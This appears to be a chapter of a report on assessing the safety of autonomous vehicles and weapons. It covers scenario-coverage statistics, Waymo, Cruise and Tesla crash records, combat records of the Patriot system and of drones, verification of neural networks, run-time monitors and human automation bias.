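To find new tactics, testers can drop the weights and search only for failures. Feng and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment, training traffic with a reward of 20 points for each crash and nothing otherwise. In one crash, three cars boxed in the car under test. But each car had only 33 possible moves at any moment (31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side), so training could not have led one to jam a satellite signal or paint a false lane marking.

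People are better at breaking a model's rules, if the simulator allows it. Dstl has a simulator in which people take part, and *Virtual testing conducted alongside live activity at AWE* describes how a team ran it beside a live British Army experiment to gather evidence that the live experiment could not provide. Soldiers playing the enemy might find tactics that no programmer had listed, though a week without a successful attack would be weak evidence that none is possible.

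### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

Every scenario catalogue leaves out situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. A learned simulator makes it easy to add unusual ones, but someone still has to think of them, and there may be no real-world run to compare with the result.

Statistical methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed can also be used to estimate how often a boat will meet new types of encounter. Suppose the team records 10,000 encounters in the strait and sorts them into types, and 15 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of encounters. Here that is 15/10,000, or 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a boat with 50 encounters a day would meet a new type about every 13 days.

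A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough minimum for the number of types still missing. It divides the square of the number of types seen once by double the number seen twice. If 15 types occurred once and five occurred twice, the estimate is 15²/(2 × 5), or about 22 missing types.

Neither figure measures how dangerous the missing types are, but the first can be used for a worst-case estimate. If the boat failed in every encounter of a new type, those encounters would add about 0.15 percentage points to its failure rate. That is 15 times the one in 10,000 from the earlier example, so an estimate based on the catalogue alone could be far too low. To reduce the added failure rate to one in 10,000, the team would have to keep recording until types seen only once made up no more than that share of all encounters.

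The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts situations into types. If it treats the same crossing in rain and in sunshine as two types, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. The team should therefore base the types on differences that could change what the boat does, though it may not know all of them. The estimate applies only while future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. A new ferry route could make it wrong, as could an enemy looking for a situation the boat has never met.

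## Accident and performance records from service

A service record covers the conditions a system actually meets, including those missing from every scenario catalogue. It can't support the first decision to field a system, because there is no record yet, but it can support later decisions to keep the system in use, expand its use or withdraw it. Driverless taxis provide the fullest public example, and most of the data concern Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

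### From crash reports to a comparison

A growing fleet will have more crashes even if its cars are getting safer. Analysts therefore divide the number of crashes by exposure, usually miles driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, covering the miles its cars drive without a human driver. It counts crashes in which someone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or the police recorded a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Minor bumps make a poor comparison, because Waymo has to report them and most human drivers don't.

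The human benchmark has to match where the fleet drives. Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. By this benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Using the San Francisco benchmark for a fleet that drove in Phoenix would overstate the human crash rate by a factor of more than three.

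Crash rates must also use the same unit to be comparable. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so analysts divide the recorded rate by 0.68 to estimate the true rate. Waymo applies this correction only to its broadest category, crashes with any reported injury, because it has no comparable estimate for the others. Human crash rates in those other categories are therefore probably too low, which favours human drivers in the comparison.

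### Waymo's results

Waymo's researchers analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark for all three outcomes: any injury, airbag deployment and serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and crashes with airbag deployment were 91 per cent rarer.

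By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, so about four-fifths of the driving came after the period the paper covers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |
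| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of independent events varies by chance. With three serious crashes, the true average could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by the human figure of 58 gives 1 to 15 per cent of the human rate, a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. The calculation treats the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

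Injuries and airbag deployments are therefore frequent enough to compare with those of human drivers. Serious injuries now are too, although that result rests on three crashes. Deaths are still too rare, because human drivers would average only about three over this distance at the national rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately and includes them in the serious-injury category. It also cites a simulation study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

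### Who has checked the figures

Peer reviewers examined the methods of the 56.7-million-mile paper, but its authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The newer results use the same methods and haven't been reviewed separately. Waymo publishes the data files, so anyone can repeat the calculation or link each crash to its federal report. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's safety claim.

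Insurance claims provide a different measure, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not independent.

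*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, across all the companies that report driverless crashes. It can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. But if intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share of the total should shrink, and both the study and Waymo's figures show that it does. In Waymo's figures, intersection collisions make up 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8 per cent of Waymo's. The share of front-to-rear collisions rises from 17 to 48 per cent, because they fall by only about half, much less than other types.

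### Is the human benchmark too easy?

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, often in an old car, so critics can object to using it as the benchmark. The claims study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with newer vehicles that have modern driver aids. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. There is no good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But a city choosing between Waymo and professional taxi drivers needs a comparison with those drivers, and Waymo says no public data are good enough to make one.

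Some other doubts matter less than they might seem to. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Trips with nobody aboard could lower the injury count, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. The human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's injury-crash rate to be no better than the human rate.

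The result is harder to extend beyond current operations. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. In addition, the comparison pools many software versions. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so old software doesn't dominate the average, but a fault introduced by the latest update would barely change it.

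### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By early December the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to NPR. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

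*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes the fault that Waymo reported in its recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. A software feature meant to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles could cause a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. The recall covered driverless software releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November.

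Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these violations, so they don't appear in its crash comparison. Its fleet could have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still be worse at stopping for school buses.

Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

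One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus while it was stopped. Human drivers are a low standard here, but the case also shows that the service record reflects the performance of both the cars and their remote staff.

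An investigator testing Waymo's claim would need to know how many buses with flashing lights its cars had met and what share of human drivers pass such buses. Cameras on the buses could help measure both. Waymo's chief safety officer has cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but neither total encounters nor miles driven is the right measure of exposure if most of the buses are driving along without flashing lights.

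In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The absence of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

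Crash averages can miss other dangerous behaviour. A car that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anything. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has told developers to fix such problems.

Even when an injury is counted, a comparison with a human driver may leave out how fast that driver would have been going before the hazard appeared. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The model may be right about the braking, but it puts the human driver in the same situation as the car. A careful driver might have been going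 more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave there.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further.

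Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and California's vehicle regulator said that the company had initially shown it only the part of the video before the car tried to pull over. The regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

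A crash count would include the event as one injury crash started by another driver, with or without the dragging. Only a description of what the car did would reveal the fault in its response, which could recur in any similar crash. The average crash rate would not have given much warning either, because so few miles had been driven. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison of crash rates in San Francisco, had only about three-quarters of a million driverless Cruise miles. Investigators need the detailed accounts and the recordings, and a way to check that the company has handed over everything.

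### Reporting rules and Tesla's record

A federal order, NHTSA's Standing General Order, requires operators of automated driving systems to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, as well as many minor ones. It doesn't require them to report the miles driven, so a national crash rate depends on mileage that companies choose to publish. California's regulators collect mileage, which Chen and Shladover used.

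The details of the order affect what outsiders can calculate. NHTSA removed crash postcodes from the form in June 2025 and restored them that September. In June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

Tesla, which began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, used to ask NHTSA to redact its descriptions of crashes. In 2026, unredacted reports showed that a remote operator was driving in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One of these operators drove up a kerb into a metal fence. Those crashes count against the service's record but provide little evidence of how well the software drives.

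Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin by early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had driven 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats Electrek's conclusion that this is about four times the human rate, based on Tesla's figure of one minor crash every 229,000 miles for the average American.

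The comparison is weak because the two figures may count different events. Tesla's 14 crashes include a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. Fourteen is also a small number, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. This just includes the figure of 98,000 that Dagens gives for Waymo. But many of Tesla's cars had safety monitors, who may have prevented crashes.

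Tesla's own evidence is no stronger. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have a 29 per cent chance of having none. "Notable" is also Tesla's own term and doesn't correspond to an outcome in the federal reports.

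Newer figures for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, came out in November 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. Without data on mileage and severity, that total can't show whether the car is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's crashes have increased faster than its miles driven, both for its taxis and for the supervised system in customers' cars. He also reports that city driving rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the supervised system's miles in about a year. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software were equally good or slightly better on each kind of road. Separate crash rates for city streets and highways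 would show whether the software had got worse.

### What combat records can offer

Military records should be valuable because no trial fully reproduces an enemy, but few allow the calculation that Waymo's data allow. Often it is unclear whether a weapon even succeeded.

The American Patriot air-defence system, which can engage targets automatically, is the best-documented case. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. The following year, the Government Accountability Office found that only about 9 per cent of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. The auditors concluded that the data couldn't establish whether the rest had succeeded or failed. A Patriot might explode near a Scud without destroying its warhead, and from the ground that could look like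 a success.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, counted eight engagements as confirmed successes and the ninth as a probable one. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements, which is a measure of how often the system was wrong when it fired. The board pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. The error rate was tiny relative to those opportunities, which is a measure of how dangerous it was to fly near the system.

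The published figures for drones in Ukraine are mostly experts' estimates. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI wrote in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS reported the same year that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An improvement that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the figures come without the number of launches, the targets attacked or the amount of jamming. Units might also save the drones with autonomous guidance for attacks that are more likely to succeed.

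The success rate also depends on where the count starts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 are lost to jamming or faults before the guidance locks on to a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The guidance succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, but the weapon succeeded in 45 per cent of launches. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer would prefer the first. Neither shows how often the software locked on to the wrong target.

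Ukraine also awards units points for strikes confirmed on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The videos are useful evidence that hits occurred, but crews have little reason to submit their misses. The scheme therefore produces a large collection of successes from an unknown number of attempts.

US forces publish a more complete record of aircraft accidents. The Air Force lists serious mishaps and flight hours for types such as the MQ-9 Reaper, so readers can calculate a mishap rate. But people fly the Reaper remotely, and the mishap rate doesn't cover strikes on the wrong target. No comparable public record appears to exist for the autonomous functions of US weapons. US forces sent three drone boats against an Iranian naval base in July 2026, but that is far too few to make up for the missing record. Even if all three succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as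 37 per cent.

Some of the secrecy is justified, since an enemy could use published data on how often a weapon fails under jamming. The authority that decides whether to keep the weapon in service can still see the classified logs. The logs would need to record every launch, the software version, whether a person or the software chose the target, and what investigators later found at the target.

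Many outcomes will stay unknown, and the authority shouldn't leave them out of its analysis. If investigators confirm that 60 of 100 strikes were on valid targets and five were on wrong ones, but can't resolve the other 35, the error rate is between 5 and 40 per cent. Counting only the resolved strikes gives about 8 per cent, which is a fair estimate only if the unresolved strikes are similar. They may well differ, because investigators often can't reach the places where the fighting is heaviest.

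## Learned components, run-time monitors and human supervisors

Trials and service records provide evidence about a system as a whole. Engineers can also gather evidence about its parts: the learned component, a run-time monitor that can overrule it, and a person who watches both. A system with all three can be much safer than its learned component alone if the monitor and the person catch the component's errors and don't fail in the same conditions.

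### Code coverage and neural networks

Testers of conventional software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. If a steering program has one branch for ships closer than 300 metres and another for ships further away, tests that use only distant ships never run the first branch, so coverage falls below 100%.

The code that runs a neural network has hardly any conditional branches. It multiplies the inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, and repeats this over several layers. Processing a single photograph therefore runs almost all of the code, so a tester can reach nearly full coverage while knowing only what the network does with that photograph.

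The nearest thing to a program branch in a neural network is an individual neuron. In many networks, a neuron passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it is either on or off. Three hundred such neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns can't occur, but those that can are still far too many to test.

Reviewers can trace a requirement to the training data, though not to particular weights. If an autonomous boat must detect small craft at 500 metres, they can count the pictures of small craft at that distance and check their labels. This is evidence that the developers supplied relevant examples, but not that the network learned the right thing from them. For instance, it may have learned to recognise a boat's wake, in which case it will miss a drifting boat.

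### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Developers usually rely on a network's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. A network that has only memorised its training pictures will do badly on the held-out ones. But if both sets come from the same cameras, places and seasons, a high score is weak evidence that the network will do well with different ones. Military rules on test sets are meant to address this by requiring some unfamiliar examples.

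A network trained on road signs from one country can be much less accurate on signs from another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on German signs and tested on Belgian and Chinese ones. The most accurate network labelled 96.5 per cent of German signs correctly, but only 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs. Its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones.

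The researchers had removed the sign types that the German collection lacks, so new types don't explain the drop. The comparison is still a little uneven, because the German collection has 43 sign types and shares only 15 with the Chinese one, and those 15 may be unusually hard or easy.

Distribution shift can also occur when familiar conditions become more or less common. Suppose the hypothetical patrol boat's detector misses 1 per cent of vessels by day and 10 per cent at night. On a test set with 95 per cent daytime pictures, it misses 1.45 per cent. On patrols split evenly between day and night, it misses 5.5 per cent. Testers can correct for this if they report day and night results separately, but not for a condition missing from the test set.

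Once the boat is in service, a fall in accuracy may go unnoticed because nobody is labelling the pictures. The operator can compare simple features of incoming pictures, such as brightness and contrast, with those of the test set. A difference is a warning that conditions have changed. To find out whether accuracy has changed too, people have to label a random sample of the new pictures.

### What formal verification proves

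Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A common property to check is local robustness. A network is locally robust around a picture x₀ if it gives the same label to every picture x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then label(x) = label(x₀)

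A colour picture only 32 pixels square has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can rise or fall by up to two brightness steps, the picture has up to 5³⁰⁷² possible variants, which is too many to test.

Verification tools calculate bounds instead. Take a toy detector with a single input, a brightness x between 0.4 and 0.6, which reports a vessel whenever its score is positive:

score = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.1) + 0.05

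The first term lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. Combining the extremes puts the score between −0.05 and 0.35, so the tool can't yet rule out a miss. It then splits the range of x in two. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the first term lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is at least 0.05. The upper half of the range gives the same lower bound. The tool has now proved that the detector reports a vessel at every brightness in the range.

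The best tools calculate tighter bounds than these and often split the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on or off. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, which is why verification can take so long.

A proof of local robustness applies only around the pictures that the team chose, which may not resemble those the boat will encounter. It doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that reports a vessel in every picture is perfectly robust. It also doesn't cover fog, which changes pixels by far more than the proof's limit of two brightness steps.

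Some researchers verify more natural changes. In one set of checks in the 2026 competition, one network slants handwritten digits, and the tools must prove that another network still classifies them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 checks and found that the classifier passed 64. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the first network can draw.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known example of network verification involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table of advice. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

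Because the network's inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write properties that cover a whole class of encounters instead of small changes to one picture. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools settled all 186 checks. The networks satisfied the property in 139 and violated it in 47.

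A network can violate a property without being dangerous. Three of the 45 networks break the rule about an intruder straight ahead, but they handle encounters where the two aircraft won't reach the same height for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" may be sensible advice. The tool finds that a network violates a property, and an engineer has to decide which of the two to correct.

These proofs also cover only the network. An aircraft could still collide if its sensors gave wrong positions or if it turned more slowly than expected. To cover more of the system, one competition benchmark combines a controller for a small drone with a model of how the drone moves, and tests whether the controller keeps the drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 checks. However, the model of the drone's movement is also a neural network that approximates the physics, so the proofs' relevance to a real drone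 depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### How much the tools can verify

Interest in verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2026, on networks that process images.

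| Network | Change that must not affect the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, with 138 million parameters | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector, pictures 52 pixels square | Small changes to the picture | Proved 66 of 72 |
| Small vision transformers with two or three layers | One brightness step per pixel | Proved 123 of 200 |
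| Indoor object recogniser | Tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | Proved 93 of 100, disproved 6 |
| Road-sign networks | Changes of 1 to 15 in each pixel value | Proved 0 of 45, disproved 36 |

A proof can succeed on a very large network if few pixels change and fail on a small one if many do, so the number of parameters is not the only limit. The method is still far from handling the camera movements on a boat, which are much larger than a hundredth of a millimetre.

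Some developers train networks specially to make verification easier, but this makes the networks considerably less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of test pictures correctly, while one specially trained network managed 83.5 per cent. Ladner and colleagues report that the verification tool could prove only 66 per cent of that network's answers both correct and robust to changes of two brightness steps. It ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the pictures, after about 17 minutes each. For a similar network and changes of eight steps, accuracy was 57 per cent and only 35 per cent of answers had a proof.

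The tools make mistakes too. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the competition's main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, compared with the winner's 123. That benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

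Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Near the boundary between two labels, rounding can change which label the network assigns, so a team should check that the proof holds for the arithmetic of the hardware that will run the network.

### Run-time monitors

Because developers can prove little about a large neural network, they often put a simpler program around it. The complex component proposes an action, a run-time monitor checks whether the action would break a fixed limit, and a simple fallback takes over if it would. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this arrangement as run-time assurance. The X-62A's safety trip system had a similar role. Run-time assurance lets engineers concentrate their strongest evidence on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which they can write by hand.

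Hand-written logic suits established verification methods. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, model a robot's software as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker can then examine the states the model can reach and show, for example, that the software never gets stuck. One of their case studies is a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The proof covers only the model, so somebody must also show that the real code matches it and that the monitor receives correct data.

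A monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the patrol boat is heading for an anchored ship at 10 metres per second and must stay 150 metres away. If the boat travels 20 metres in the two seconds it takes to respond and another 100 metres while stopping, the monitor must act when the ship is 150 + 20 + 100 = 270 metres away. In a crowded strait, a limit this wide could make the boat stop repeatedly.

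Unnecessary stops also carry risks. If the monitor wrongly stops the boat once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops causes an accident because a following ship can't turn away, false alarms alone cause one accident every million hours.

The fallback must also work in whatever conditions triggered it. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. It must do this without satellite navigation, and a collision with the mine's structure could, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion.

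### When the monitor fails with the component

Suppose the learned component makes a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these errors. If the misses are independent of the conditions that cause the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is:

(1 / 10,000) × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000 hours

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the errors arise in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as heavy rain that hides small boats from both the camera and the radar. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1 per cent of the rest:

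(1 / 10,000) × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 1.09 in 100,000 hours

The system is now about eleven times worse. Improving the monitor's performance in good weather would hardly help, because the rate would still be one in 100,000 hours even if it caught every error there. To bring the rate down to about two in a million hours, the team would have to cut the share of errors that occur in blinding conditions from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

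Tests can easily miss this dependence. By the formula for failure-free testing, a monitor must catch 299 errors in a row to support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The component would take about three million hours to make 299 errors, so testers inject faults deliberately. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on grasping space debris in which run-time monitors detected injected faults. But if the patrol boat's testers inject all 299 faults in clear weather, the monitor could catch every one and still fail to detect errors in rain.

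Naturally occurring errors would reveal the problem sooner. If the monitor really misses 10.9 per cent of them, a sample of 26 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one miss. Collecting 26 would still take 260,000 hours, so the team will probably need simulations or recordings of bad conditions.

Giving the monitor different sensors reduces the dependence, as long as the same weather doesn't affect both sets. The monitor can also trigger a response when its sensors can't detect hazards reliably. If the radar picture is too noisy to show a kayak, the boat can slow down or return home without waiting for a contact to appear.

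### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

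The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. It didn't recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and its braking wasn't designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent monitor. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that Uber had turned it off and had also ruled out immediate emergency braking by the test system. The company relied on the operator instead. According to *US safety board chair criticizes Uber for 2018 fatal self-driving crash*, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations that Volvo later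 ran, presumably with its braking system on.

Uber's operator was looking at her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board blamed these failings on Uber's poor safety culture.

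The board also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. A rough calculation supports this. At a steady 39 miles per hour, the car would have covered about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in about 22 metres, so the operator could have started braking more than four seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time. At night a person may notice a pedestrian later than the car's sensors do, which would have shortened the time available.

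To treat the operator as a safeguard, an assessor would have needed evidence of how often operators looked away, not just evidence that she was in the driver's seat. Recordings from a driver-facing camera could have provided this.

### Experiments on human reliance

Even attentive supervisors can show automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine, for example by following wrong advice. They can also show algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is right.

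Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

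People's background in AI made a modest difference. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The drop to 16 per cent is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions about AI correctly.

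Switching is also a poor measure of bias, since a person who switches to correct advice improves their answer. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

In a follow-up, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds.

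Kahn and colleagues say they calculated those percentages from rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public almost match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, about 520 and 1,580. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed, so it is weak evidence of aversion.

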